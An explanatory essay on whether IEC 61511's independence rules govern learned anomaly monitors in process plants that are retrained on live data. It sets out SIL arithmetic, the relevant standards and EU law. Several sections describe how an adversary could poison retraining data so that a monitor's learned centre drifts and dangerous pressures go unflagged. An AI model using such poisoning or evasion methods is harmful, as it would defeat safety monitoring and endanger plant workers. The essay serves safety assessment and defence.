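# Do the independence rules of IEC 61511 apply to AI monitors retrained on data an adversary can influence?

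## Safety instrumented systems, learned monitors and retraining

IEC 61511 is the international standard for the automatic systems that shut down a chemical plant, refinery or similar process when it becomes dangerous. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2003, replaced it with a second edition in 2016 and amended that edition in 2017. The IEC (2026) catalogue still offers the amended text as Part 1 of the series, the part that contains the requirements. IEC 61511 applies a more general standard, IEC 61508, to the process industries. ISA's *Functional Safety* (2018), the American adoption of the second edition, includes chemicals, oil and gas, pharmaceuticals and food among these industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition unchanged and is free to read.

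Some plants now also run learned monitors, which are models trained to flag or block abnormal or dangerous behaviour. Operators retrain these models on data collected during operation, because plants change. Anyone who can influence that data can influence what the monitor classifies as normal.

### From sensor to valve

A safety instrumented system (SIS) consists of sensors, a logic solver and final elements. In an invented example, a vessel normally runs at 20 bar. A pressure transmitter, the sensor, sends its reading to the logic solver, typically a programmable controller, which compares it with a fixed limit of 28 bar. Above that limit, the logic solver cuts the power to a shutdown valve, the final element, which closes and stops the feed. Engineers often choose a valve that closes when it loses power, so that a severed cable also stops the process. Under the first edition of IEC 61511,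 the SIS must then hold the process in its safe state until a reset, unless the system's specification provides otherwise.

Closing this valve on high pressure is one safety instrumented function (SIF), or protective task. A single SIS may perform several SIFs, each with its own sensors and valves but sharing a logic solver. Each SIF must finish its work within the process safety time, a term introduced in the second edition. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains this as the interval between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that would follow if the SIF did not act. If the pressure in the vessel can climb from 20 bar to a rupture in two minutes, a trip that takes three minutes cannot prevent the rupture, even if its parts are reliable.

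### Protection layers and their arithmetic

The trip at 28 bar rarely has to act, because the basic process control system (BPCS), the ordinary control system that runs the plant, keeps the vessel near 20 bar. The trip is needed only when something upstream of it has gone wrong. If the trip also fails, a relief valve opens at 30 bar and vents the vessel.

Each of these is a protection layer, which the first edition defines as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". The definition is wide enough to include the size of a vessel, a relief valve and even an emergency plan, according to the notes in the Bureau of Indian Standards text. A diagram in the standard orders the layers from the inside out, starting with control and monitoring, followed by prevention (alarms that an operator answers, the SIS, mechanical protection), mitigation after a release,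 and emergency response by the plant and the surrounding community.

Analysts measure a layer by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails to act when needed. The inverse, 1/PFD, is the layer's risk reduction credit, the factor by which the analysis assumes the layer lowers the frequency of an accident. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, a training presentation by a Honeywell safety engineer (Goteti, 2020), gives typical PFDs of 0.1 for a control loop, 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm and 0.01 for a relief valve.

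Goteti's worked case is a smaller relative of the 20-bar vessel. Its control loop holds 3 bar, an alarm sounds at 3.5, an SIS trips at 3.75, a relief valve opens at 4 and the vessel can withstand 5. The control loop fails about once in ten years. With f₀ as the frequency of that first failure, the frequency of a rupture is

f = f₀ × PFD(trip) × PFD(relief valve) = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

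or once in 100,000 years, which is the target in the example for an accident that kills one person. Goteti assumes that the escaping material always ignites, so ignition brings no further reduction. The alarm at 3.5 bar earns no credit in this sum. It runs in the same controller whose failure starts the accident, so it could hardly count as a separate defence.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that a single event also disables the trip and the relief valve together once in every thousand demands. The chance that both fail then rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, making the rupture eleven times as frequent, although each device alone is almost as reliable as before. Engineers call it a common cause failure when one event makes two or more channels or layers fail. Many of IEC 61511's independence requirements exist to keep the probability of such failures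 low.

For safety instrumented functions the standard sorts the PFD into four grades, the safety integrity levels (SILs). *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of workshop slides, lists the ranges for demand mode, the usual mode in the process industry:

| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction (1/PFD) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
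| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |

Goteti describes the trip in the worked case as SIL 2, though a PFD of exactly 0.01 is in the SIL 1 range, at the boundary with SIL 2. SIL 4 is largely theoretical in this industry. Under the first edition of IEC 61511, designers were to avoid it where reasonably practicable. The second edition dropped the special clause on SIL 4, which Primatech attributes to a prevailing view that process plants should not use SIL 4 functions at all.

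Demand mode means the function acts only in response to a demand, such as a pressure excursion. HSE, the British safety regulator, applies PFD to systems that face a demand no more than once a year. For systems that act more often or continuously, it uses a failure rate per hour, because a function in constant use has no long idle periods between demands. The 28-bar trip is a low-demand function. A learned monitor that checks every reading is harder to classify, since it runs continuously but rarely has a dangerous condition to detect.

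### Random and systematic failure

A PFD figure like 0.01 comes from a failure rate and a test interval. Suppose hidden faults disable a shutdown valve at a rate of λ per year, and technicians test the valve every T years and repair what they find. A fault then lies undiscovered for half the test interval on average, so the average PFD is roughly λT/2 as long as λT is small. With λ = 0.02 and a yearly test, this comes to 0.01. The calculation works because valves, relays and transmitters wear out. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a large number of similar valves will stick at a fairly steady rate. The standard calls such failures random hardware failures.

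A systematic failure follows from a flaw in design, software or procedure. If an engineer enters a trip limit of 38 bar where the specification has 28, the trip fails on every demand below 38 bar, and a new transmitter will not help. The first edition describes such a failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a modification that removes the cause can eliminate it. Another note states that the part of safety integrity concerning these failures "cannot usually be quantified". The Bureau of Indian Standards text explains that this is because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. Records of worn valves, for example, do not show how often an engineer will mistype a trip limit.

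The second edition appears to keep the distinction. In the contents list of ISA's text, the clause that the first edition headed "SIF probability of failure" is now "Quantification of random failure", which describes more exactly what the calculation covers.

Software makes the unquantified part larger. *Functional safety* (2016), a paper for an Australian conference on safety control systems, points out that programmable systems have hidden complexity and latent faults, and that engineers cannot completely determine how they will fail. The standard addresses this with a procedure in which engineers specify the function, verify each step against the specification, test the result, and control changes afterwards. A SIL therefore stands for both a number and this procedure, and the number is poor evidence that a trip will work if nobody has followed the procedure.

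### Learned monitors and drift

An engineer chose the 28-bar limit, but in a learned monitor the data determine the corresponding limit. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes the usual sequence: developers prepare a data set, split it into training, validation and test sets, use a training algorithm to tune the model's parameters, and deploy the result. Once the model is in use, operators watch its inputs and outputs and send it back for retraining when its performance falls. One of the difficulties the paper lists is that training implements a specification only indirectly. The model learns the boundary between normal and abnormal from examples rather than from a written rule.

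The most detailed official account of where such models sit in a plant is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies locally. One level higher, models analyse data from the control system for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. CISA expects that as operators gain experience, "software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection". However, the agencies hold that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant.

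The vessel has a simple monitor with a learned centre, which training calculates from past pressure readings. The monitor raises an alarm when a reading is more than 2 bar from that centre. With the centre at 20 bar, it raises no alarm between 18 and 22 bar.

Now the plant switches to a different product, and the vessel properly runs at 23 bar. The monitor alarms continuously. This is drift, a change over time in what normal operation looks like, which makes an old model inaccurate. (CISA uses "model drift" for the resulting loss of accuracy and mentions changes to production processes as one source of it.) Retraining on the new readings moves the centre to 23 bar, so the monitor is silent between 21 and 25 bar and the alarms stop. The trip stays at 28 bar because the new product does not require a different setting.

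Retraining matters for safety. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators, add to their mental load and can contribute to safety incidents, and an alarm that a crew has learned to ignore no longer protects them. The agencies therefore advise operators to keep updating models with new plant data to reduce false positives and false negatives. The same passage advises them to add data poisoning to their threat models. Both recommendations are sound, but updating a model with new plant data also gives an adversary who can influence that data a way to poison the model.

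### Poisoning and evasion

Two kinds of attack on a learned monitor can look alike from the control room, because in both a dangerous pressure raises no alarm. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, distinguishes them by when the attacker intervenes. In evasion, the attacker alters the input to a trained model during deployment. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples used to train the model.

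In an evasion attack on the vessel, the true pressure might be 25 bar and the learned centre 20. The attacker changes the signal on its way to the monitor so that it reads 21, and no alarm sounds. The monitor is unchanged, so once the attacker stops interfering, the next accurate reading of 25 sets off the alarm.

In a poisoning attack, the adversary influences the readings that will be used in the next retraining. If those readings creep upward, the monitor's centre follows, say from 20 to 23 bar. A true pressure of 25 bar then raises no alarm, even if nobody is tampering with anything at that moment. The effect lasts until somebody retrains the monitor on clean data or restores an earlier version. The attacker needs no access to the model's code or parameters. NIST uses a separate term, "model poisoning", for attacks that change the parameters directly. The attacker could falsify the signals,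 but genuine readings might also work, since a person with authority over the control set point could run the vessel slightly high during the weeks when the monitor collects its data.

NIST's two stages are easy to tell apart when a model trains once and then stays fixed, but harder to separate when it is retrained on live data. A reading that the monitor checks on Monday may be used to retrain it on Friday, so anyone with access to the plant's ordinary measurements also has access to the training set.

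If the centre reached 26 bar, the monitor would be silent from 24 to 28 bar, and the pressure could rise through that range to the trip limit without a warning. A monitor centred on 26 bar would also raise an alarm at the normal 20 bar, so the attacker would have to keep the readings moving with the centre. The trip would still act at 28 bar and the relief valve would still open at 30, provided that both work. But if a risk analysis had counted on the monitor and the operator's response for a tenfold risk reduction, that reduction would be lost, and the loss would not appear in the hardware's failure records.

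### Two questions about the standard

Whether IEC 61511 applies to a monitor like this one depends more on the task the plant assigns to it and the risk reduction credited to it in the risk analysis than on the fact that it learns. CISA counts one class of SIS as AI that does not use machine learning, so the label "AI" does very little to settle whether the standard applies.

The reasoning behind the standard's rules may hold for the monitor even where the rules have no legal or contractual force, and may not hold where they do. The risk reductions from separate layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently, and this applies to a learned layer as much as to a valve. The division of failures into random and systematic fits the monitor less well. A poisoned monitor does not wear out at a steady rate, so λT/2 does not apply to it. Its failure has a definite cause and will recur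 under the same conditions, which makes it systematic by the first edition's definition. But that edition's examples of systematic causes are human errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and operation, whereas an adversary can introduce this flaw after the monitor has passed every test, at a time they choose, through the retraining meant to keep it accurate.

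## When the standard binds a learned monitor

IEC 61511 is voluntary and binds a plant only when a regulator, a contract or the company's own rules adopt it. National process safety requirements take precedence over it, according to the introduction to the first edition. The standard also covers only the process industries. The 2003 text reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards lists chemicals, oil refining, oil and gas production, pulp and paper, and non-nuclear power generation. iTeh Standards' catalogue page for the second edition, *IEC 61511-1:2016*, also lists pharmaceuticals and mining.

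Within that sector, the standard applies to a safety instrumented function only if the risk reduction it must deliver is SIL 1 or higher. Whether the standard applies to the monitor on the 20-bar vessel therefore depends on whether the plant puts the monitor inside a safety function, credits it with risk reduction outside the SIS, or uses it only for advice.

### Inside a safety function

Suppose engineers connect the monitor to the shutdown valve, so that the valve closes whenever the pressure is more than 2 bar from the learned centre, and the risk analysis relies on this for a risk reduction factor of 50. The monitor then performs part of a SIL 1 function, so the whole standard applies to it, including the rules on requirements specification, design, validation, proof testing and control of modifications.

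Writing the specification is already difficult. The first edition requires it to describe the SIS measurements "and their trip points". *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university textbook chapter by Lundteigen, includes the same item in a longer list from the second edition. This monitor's upper trip point is its centre plus 2 bar, and the centre moves at every retraining, so an engineer cannot specify the number in advance. The engineer could specify a range that the limit must never leave, but that range would then largely serve as the trip point.

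A model can also become part of the SIS without commanding a valve. A plant might train one on the shutdown valve's normal closing time so that it raises an alarm when the valve begins to stick. Under clause 11.3 of the first edition, if safety depends on an operator responding with a specific action, such as closing another valve by hand, the alarm counts as part of the SIS and must be independent of the BPCS. If the alarm only prompts the operator to call for a repair, it may stay in the BPCS, but the plant must still test it and control changes to it along with the rest of the SIS.

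### Outside the SIS, with credit

More likely, the monitor raises an alarm, an operator responds, and the risk analysis credits the two together with some risk reduction. Clause 9.4.2 of the first edition limits the risk reduction factor claimed for a BPCS that does not conform to the standard to below 10. Under clause 9.4.3, a plant that claims more than 10 must design the BPCS to the standard's requirements. SIL 1 also begins at 10, so a plant making a larger claim would in effect be claiming a safety instrumented function.

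A monitor on its own server only loosely fits the definition of a BPCS, which describes a system whose outputs make the process run as desired. But the standard's diagram of protection layers groups monitoring systems and process alarms with the BPCS, and moving the alarm to another computer would hardly exempt a plant from the limit.

The second edition adds that a plant may claim at most two such layers for a BPCS, with a combined risk reduction of 100, as the safety engineer Angela Summers explains in Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*. This implies a factor of 10 for each, which the 2003 wording did not quite allow.

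Goteti's worked case, introduced above, shows what such a credit is worth. A control failure once in ten years, a trip with a PFD of 0.01 and a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 gave one rupture in 100,000 years. If the analyst credits a separate learned monitor and the operator's response with a factor of 10, a trip with a PFD of 0.1 is enough for the same result:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year.

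The plant can therefore install a cheaper trip or test it less often. If somebody later poisons the monitor so that it stays silent, ruptures become ten times as frequent, at one every 10,000 years, and the weaker trip cannot compensate. If the excursion starts outside the control system, for example with a blocked outlet, two credited alarms could on paper replace a trip with a PFD of 0.01, since either arrangement is credited with a risk reduction factor of 100.

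The standard places few other demands on a credited monitor. According to the introduction to the first edition, it addresses other safety systems only to account for their contribution when setting the requirements for the SIS. Clause 9.5 requires the plant to assess whether its layers could fail together, and the assessment may be qualitative. These clauses do not govern how the plant trains the monitor or how often it retrains it.

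Summers mentions a stricter rule in the second edition, under which a plant that claims a combined risk reduction above 10,000 for several instrumented safeguards against the same event must justify it with a quantitative analysis of systematic failures. A factor of 10 for a learned monitor, 10 for another alarm and 1,000 for a trip would together exceed that threshold. It is hard to see what figures the analysis would use for poisoning, because a monitor's past failures are weak evidence of what an adversary will try next.

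### Advisory, with no credit

If the risk analysis gives the monitor no credit, IEC 61511 sets no requirements for it as long as it cannot interfere with the SIS. This condition is easy to breach. Under clause 11.2.2 of the first edition, when an SIS also performs non-safety functions, any hardware or software that could harm a safety function counts as part of the SIS and must meet the highest SIL involved. This rule could cover an advisory model running on the logic solver. It could also cover a model that sends values to the SIS, because under the standard, incorrect information from the BPCS must not compromise safety.

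The monitor may also affect safety by changing how operators behave. The specification for each safety function includes an assumed demand rate, which is how often the plant will need the function. If operators start to take the monitor's silence as reassurance and run the vessel closer to 28 bar, the trip will face more demands than its designers assumed, even though the risk analysis still gives the monitor no credit. The move from setpoints to anomaly detection that CISA expects could happen gradually in this way.

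IEC 61508, the parent standard, has a broader scope. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists an "information-based decision support tool where erroneous results may affect safety" among the systems to which IEC 61508 can apply. A monitor that only gives advice could well meet this description. To keep a monitor outside both standards, a plant operator needs to show that a wrong output would not affect safety, and leaving the monitor out of the risk analysis is not enough to show this.

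IEC 61511 does not cover monitors in warehouses, hospitals or data centres, whatever their role. Its reasoning about independent layers may still be sound there, and a company can choose to follow it, but the credit limit of 10 is not binding. Machinery has its own standards, such as IEC 62061, and IEC 61508 is the general standard.

### The exclusion in clause 11.5.5.6

IEC 61511 mentions artificial intelligence in a clause about buying controllers. A plant normally buys a logic solver designed to IEC 61508. It may instead use a general-purpose programmable controller if experience shows that it is suitable, a route known as prior use. For this route at SIL 2, clause 11.5.5.6 of the first edition requires a formal assessment. The plant must show, among other things, that the controller's code is protected against modification, that engineers have tested the device by deliberately inserting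 faults, and that "the system does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration".

The second edition keeps this exclusion under the same clause number. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and takes part in the committees that develop the standard, discussed the clause on the company's podcast. He considers AI "off the table" in process safety for now because engineers can already define quite precisely how to recognise a dangerous condition in a plant. He expects the committees to return to the question in the next decade or so and probably replace the exclusion with requirements.

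The exclusion is narrow. At SIL 1, a plant that relies on prior use must meet four conditions under clause 11.5.5.5, none of which mentions AI. At SIL 3, the standard does not accept a general-purpose controller on prior use. The clause does not cover sensors, valves, controllers designed to IEC 61508 or anything outside the SIS. It also has little practical effect, since Marszal considers the SIL 2 assessment close to impossible and has carried it out for only two companies. For one of them, replacing the controllers on offshore platforms would have cost even more.

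This does not make a learned monitor acceptable at SIL 1, because a monitor that changes with its data would have difficulty meeting most of the four conditions there. The plant must understand the controller's unsafe failure modes, configure it to deal with them, have evidence that the built-in software has a good history in safety applications, and protect the device against unauthorised or unintended modification.

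A learned monitor will rarely enter an SIS by this route. Developers usually write them in a general-purpose programming language, which the standard calls a full variability language. Clause 11.5.6 of the first edition requires a logic solver programmed this way to comply with Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508, and clause 12 sets the same requirement for the application software. Marszal confirms that the second edition still allows no prior-use route for these devices.

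### What IEC 61508-3 recommends

Tables in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the parent standard, grade design techniques by SIL. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the software architecture table grades both artificial intelligence for fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration "NR", not recommended, from SIL 2 to SIL 4. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), AI for fault correction is "neither recommended nor not recommended".

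A "not recommended" rating is weaker than a ban. According to Lundteigen, it means that the standard strongly advises against the technique and that a developer who uses it anyway should justify the choice.

The row on AI also probably does not cover a learned monitor. Braband and Schäbe argue that the table refers to software that responds to a fault in the control system itself. AI that forms the normal logic of a safety function would be a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault. This reading of the text seems right. The vessel's monitor classifies pressures and does not repair anything. The explanatory part of the standard describes AI as an efficient aid for forecasting faults and supervising equipment, since developers might derive its rules directly from the specification. That description fits earlier rule-based systems much better than a model trained on pressure readings.

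Dynamic reconfiguration is closer to retraining. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats repeated learning as a form of dynamic reconfiguration, and therefore as something that current safety standards forbid or strongly discourage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, makes a finer distinction in its notes on the same table. It gives a robot that adjusts its own weights as it learns as an example of dynamic reconfiguration, while regular updates go through a managed process. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report in full.

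Under that interpretation, a monitor that shifts its centre after every pressure reading reconfigures itself. If engineers retrain the monitor each Friday, test the result and install it as a new version, they are updating it. A script that retrains and installs the model every Friday without human review is harder to classify, because it runs on a schedule, as an update would, but nobody manages the change.

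Lundteigen goes further than the table and writes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI. She argues that AI lacks properties the standard expects of safety software. The specification of an AI system is implicit in its training data, engineers cannot review its code for design faults in the usual way, its workings are not transparent, and its behaviour may change as performance degrades. This argument is stronger than the two rows because it does not depend on what "artificial intelligence" means in the table. Some of it applies only to complex models, since a monitor with one learned number is easy to understand. But the objection about the specification applies in full even to that simple monitor, because whoever supplies the readings helps to decide what counts as normal.

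### TR 5469 and the documents that follow it

TR 5469 does not impose requirements. It sets out a way to classify AI in safety-related systems, which it presents as an example, and one part of the classification is the role that the AI plays:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, able to make automated decisions | No |
| A2 | In the safety-related system without automated decisions, for example for diagnosis | No |
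| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety-related system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Possible |

A monitor that can close the shutdown valve belongs at level A1, and one that only diagnoses a sticking valve within the SIS belongs at A2. An advisory monitor is at level D if the plant has isolated it well enough. Otherwise it is at level C. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act.

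Level C includes AI that provides additional risk reduction, but only if its failure is "not critical to the level of acceptable risk". In the worked example above, losing the monitor made ruptures ten times as frequent as the target allows. That is critical in the ordinary sense of the word, so a monitor should probably satisfy the requirements of level A if the plant needs its credit to meet the target. But IEC 61511 accepts the same monitor with a limit of 10 and an assessment of common failures.

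The other part of the classification sorts the technology into three classes. In Class I, developers can apply existing safety standards. In Class II, they can apply them only in part, but further methods can fill the gap. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk far enough. TR 5469 places deep learning models mostly in Classes II and III. It allows engineers to treat a model as Class I if they can analyse and verify its parameters after training, which would be simple for the single centre of the vessel's monitor. But they would have to repeat the check after each retraining, and a centre calculated correctly from poisoned readings would still pass a check of the arithmetic.

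The report's introduction says that continuous learning undermines verification, because the model gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The report also says that an attacker can insert malicious training data, although it calls this "model poisoning", a term that NIST reserves for direct changes to the parameters. An attacker may design the data so that the model passes its normal tests while the flaw stays dormant. The precautions include records of where the data came from, control over who can access them, and light retraining on a locally protected source. The report leaves the control of cyber attacks as such to security standards.

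Myklebust and colleagues describe a forthcoming technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as the successor that will contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the specification's scope includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

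New editions of the older standards are also in preparation. According to TR 5469, the rows on AI and dynamic reconfiguration are under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3. Lundteigen's chapter, which is recent enough to cite Norwegian guidance from 2026, still treats the 2010 edition as current. Marszal reports in another Kenexis episode that the next edition of IEC 61511 will simplify its software requirements again, but he gives no date.

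### European law and government guidance

Unlike these standards, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has legal force, and its scope is different. Its Annex III, from which Myklebust and colleagues quote, lists as high-risk AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A pressure monitor could be on this list if it were used in a gas network, but would not be if it were used in a polymer plant.

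The Act's second route covers AI that serves as a safety component of a product, if the product falls under certain EU product laws and needs assessment by an outside body. Pressure equipment is one of those products, so a monitor that a manufacturer supplies with a vessel might qualify. The Act's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, even if they do not perform a safety function, so it could cover a monitor that IEC 61511 treats as advisory.

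If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 of the Act requires its developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

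This exception is practical because a plant would otherwise need a new assessment each time it updated a monitor, but it could also help an attacker. If the provider has documented that the centre may move between 18 and 24 bar, retraining on poisoned data could move it from 20 to 23 bar without that change by itself triggering a new assessment. The duty to guard against poisoning would still apply.

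As adopted, the Act applied these duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to safety components of products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A plant that relies on either date can check it in the current consolidated text.

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning. A compressor counts as machinery, but a plain pressure vessel does not. The requirement clearly includes components that keep learning in use, but it is less clear whether it includes a model that engineers retrain elsewhere and then reinstall.

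Following the functional safety standards does not automatically satisfy these laws. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* noted in 2022 that the European version of IEC 61508 can support a manufacturer's declaration but is not a harmonised standard, the kind manufacturers can use to demonstrate compliance with EU legislation. Myklebust and colleagues sketch how TS 22440 could become a harmonised standard, by way of a European standard that has an annex linking it to the law and is published in the EU's Official Journal.

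The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is only advice. Its recommendation to keep updating models appears to conflict with TR 5469, which allows learning during operation only at level D. An operator can follow both by returning a model to development, retraining and testing it there, and reinstalling it. This takes longer, and an operator dealing with many false alarms will be tempted to skip it.

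### Whether AI belongs inside a safety function

Marszal's main argument for keeping AI out is that it isn't needed. A high-pressure trip compares one number with another, and a model trained on examples would add uncertainty without improving the comparison. This is convincing for the 28-bar trip, but less so for hazards that no single measurement reveals, such as a slow change in the relation between temperature, flow and pressure. A learned monitor may detect something there that a fixed limit misses. TR 5469 mentions this potential for new methods of risk reduction.

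Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, would admit AI by treating it as a statistical model. Ordinary safety software has only systematic faults, which engineers try to remove. A trained model also makes errors at some rate, and Braband and Schäbe would charge that rate to the budget for random failures at the required SIL. Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into two groups by comparing one measurement with a threshold z. If the measurement in the second group has a mean m and a standard deviation σ, the classifier misses a member of that group with probability

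β = Φ((z − m)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the vessel's readings in a dangerous condition have a mean of 25 bar and a standard deviation of 1 bar. With the centre at 20 bar, the monitor raises an alarm above 22 bar and misses a dangerous reading with probability Φ(−3), or about 0.0013, which is low enough for a SIL 1 function. If a poisoned retraining moves the centre to 23 bar, the threshold rises to 25 bar and the probability of a miss becomes Φ(0), or one half. The formula is correct in both cases, but an assessor who calculated β before the retraining would have certified a number that no longer applies. Braband and Schäbe require training data that are representative of real operation, and an adversary who chooses the readings violates that requirement.

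A learned monitor is hard to justify by its record of safe operation. The scheme that Braband and Schäbe cite requires three million hours without failure for SIL 1, which is more than 340 years for a single device. Lundteigen points out that software upgrades can invalidate such field experience. If each retraining counts as such an upgrade, a monitor retrained weekly would never accumulate more than 168 hours of valid experience.

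Other researchers doubt that SILs are the right tool for this. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that developers can hardly apply fixed rules linking a SIL to a list of measures when the software uses machine learning. It proposes assurance cases instead, in which the developer argues from evidence that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. An assurance case could address poisoning directly, but it depends more on the reviewer's judgement.

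Lundteigen does not exclude AI in principle, despite her reading of the 2010 edition. In the 2024 presentation by Myklebust and colleagues, she foresees AI inside a safety function in rare cases, which would add phases to the safety lifecycle. The plant would first decide on the AI's tasks and level of autonomy, analyse the risks the AI introduces, and write a specification for it. The next phases would be data preparation, training, validation and integration. In operation, the plant would monitor the inputs for drift and the outputs for loss of performance, and return to the training phase if the model needed retraining. She adds that existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases, and that how to divide them between IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 is still undecided.

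Her proposal has the advantage that somebody has to decide whether to retrain the monitor and document the decision. However, a gradual rise in readings from 20 to 23 bar looks like drift whether the plant has changed its product or an adversary has changed the readings, and the lifecycle would lead the plant to retrain in both cases. If the monitor is exposed to poisoning, somebody would have to find out why the readings rose before the new data reach the model.

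## Independence, and training data as a shared cause of failure

IEC 61511 has no clause on training data, but several of its clauses limit how far one system may affect another. A monitor that learns from the plant's readings depends on every device that produces or stores them. An assessor can use the independence clauses to judge whether that dependence is acceptable.

### The independence clauses

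Clause 9.5 of the first edition covers all the layers that a risk analysis relies on. The plant must assess whether failures shared between the layers, or between the layers and the BPCS, are sufficiently unlikely compared with the integrity the layers need. The clause names common cause, common mode and dependent failures. Under the second edition's definition, which Primatech reproduces, common cause failures share a cause and are not consequences of each other. Common mode failures are concurrent failures with identical faults. Dependent failure is a broader term for any failure whose probability is not simply the product of the separate probabilities.

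If a fault in the BPCS makes it record false pressures and the monitor then learns from them, the monitor fails as a consequence of that fault. This is a dependent failure, so the plant has to assess it, even though it is not strictly a common cause failure.

The assessment must consider independence, diversity, physical separation and common causes of failure between the layers. In the second edition, the clause is numbered 9.4 and lists the same four considerations, as Marszal explains on the Kenexis podcast. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives plugging as an example, since material that blocks a relief valve might also block the sensors of an SIS. Physical separation helps little if the same fluid reaches both devices, or if two layers learn from the same readings.

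Clause 11.2 covers the design of the SIS. Under clause 11.2.4 of the first edition, a BPCS that the plant does not intend to qualify to the standard must be "separate and independent" as far as the functional integrity of the SIS requires. The second edition applies this requirement to the design of the SIS instead. Clause 11.2.9 of the first edition requires designers to consider every aspect of independence and dependence between the SIS, the BPCS and the other layers.

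Clause 11.2.10 forbids a control system and a safety function from sharing a device whose failure would both create a demand on the safety function and disable it, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. For example, the controller and the 28-bar trip on the vessel might use the same pressure transmitter. If it sticks at 19 bar, the controller, set to hold 20 bar, keeps feeding the vessel, and the trip never acts because it also reads 19 bar. If the transmitter fails in this way 0.01 times a year, the pressure will pass the trip limit without the trip acting about once a century, however reliable the logic solver and the valve are. According to the clause's note, the added risk depends on the dangerous failure rate of the shared component.

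Clause 11.2.2 comes closest to addressing retraining. It treats anything that could harm a safety function as part of the SIS. Note 2 in the first edition defines adequate independence for an SIS that also performs non-safety functions. Neither a failure of a non-safety function nor "programming access to the non-safety software functions" may be capable of causing a dangerous failure of a safety function. The condition on programming access applies even when nothing has failed, so an engineer authorized to change a minor display or calculation must not be able to disable the trip by doing so.

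When Marszal reads out clause 11.2.2 of the second edition on the Kenexis podcast, he mentions no such note, although he reads the notes to the next two clauses. A plant that wants to cite the note should check the current text. The requirement itself remains, and Marszal says it aims to keep non-safety functions "non-interfering". In his example, switches that report whether a shutdown valve has moved may use SIS hardware, as long as a fault in the switches or their alarm cannot stop the valve from closing.

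### Sufficient independence and integrated systems

These clauses require enough independence to support the risk reduction that the plant claims, not total separation. Two notes to clause 11.2.4 allow the BPCS and the SIS to exchange operating information and even share devices, provided this does not compromise the safety functions. Marszal complains that the standard goes on to weaken the principle of separation, but his own analysis supports some sharing. According to the Kenexis episode on clause 9, his fault trees indicate that two control-system layers that share only a processor can reach a combined risk reduction of 100, but not 1,000.

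Suppliers have used this latitude to bring control and safety systems closer together. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance for plant operators, describes four architectures:

| Architecture | What the BPCS and the SIS share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, not even engineering software |
| Interfaced | A simple data link between separate logic solvers |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation |
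| Common | The logic solver, and possibly racks of input and output modules |

In 2017 the Association found that integrated systems were increasingly prevalent, while common systems were still few. One argument for integrated systems is that a single supplier has to address common causes explicitly, typically by building in diverse hardware and software, and an outside body certifies the result. An air-gapped pair from two suppliers gives the plant some assurance simply because different teams designed the parts. But the Association warns that with integration the same people may engineer, modify and maintain both systems, and that cyber security risks increase. Marszal sees almost no reason to use one combined system for control and safety, because the plant would need formal approval for every change of set point.

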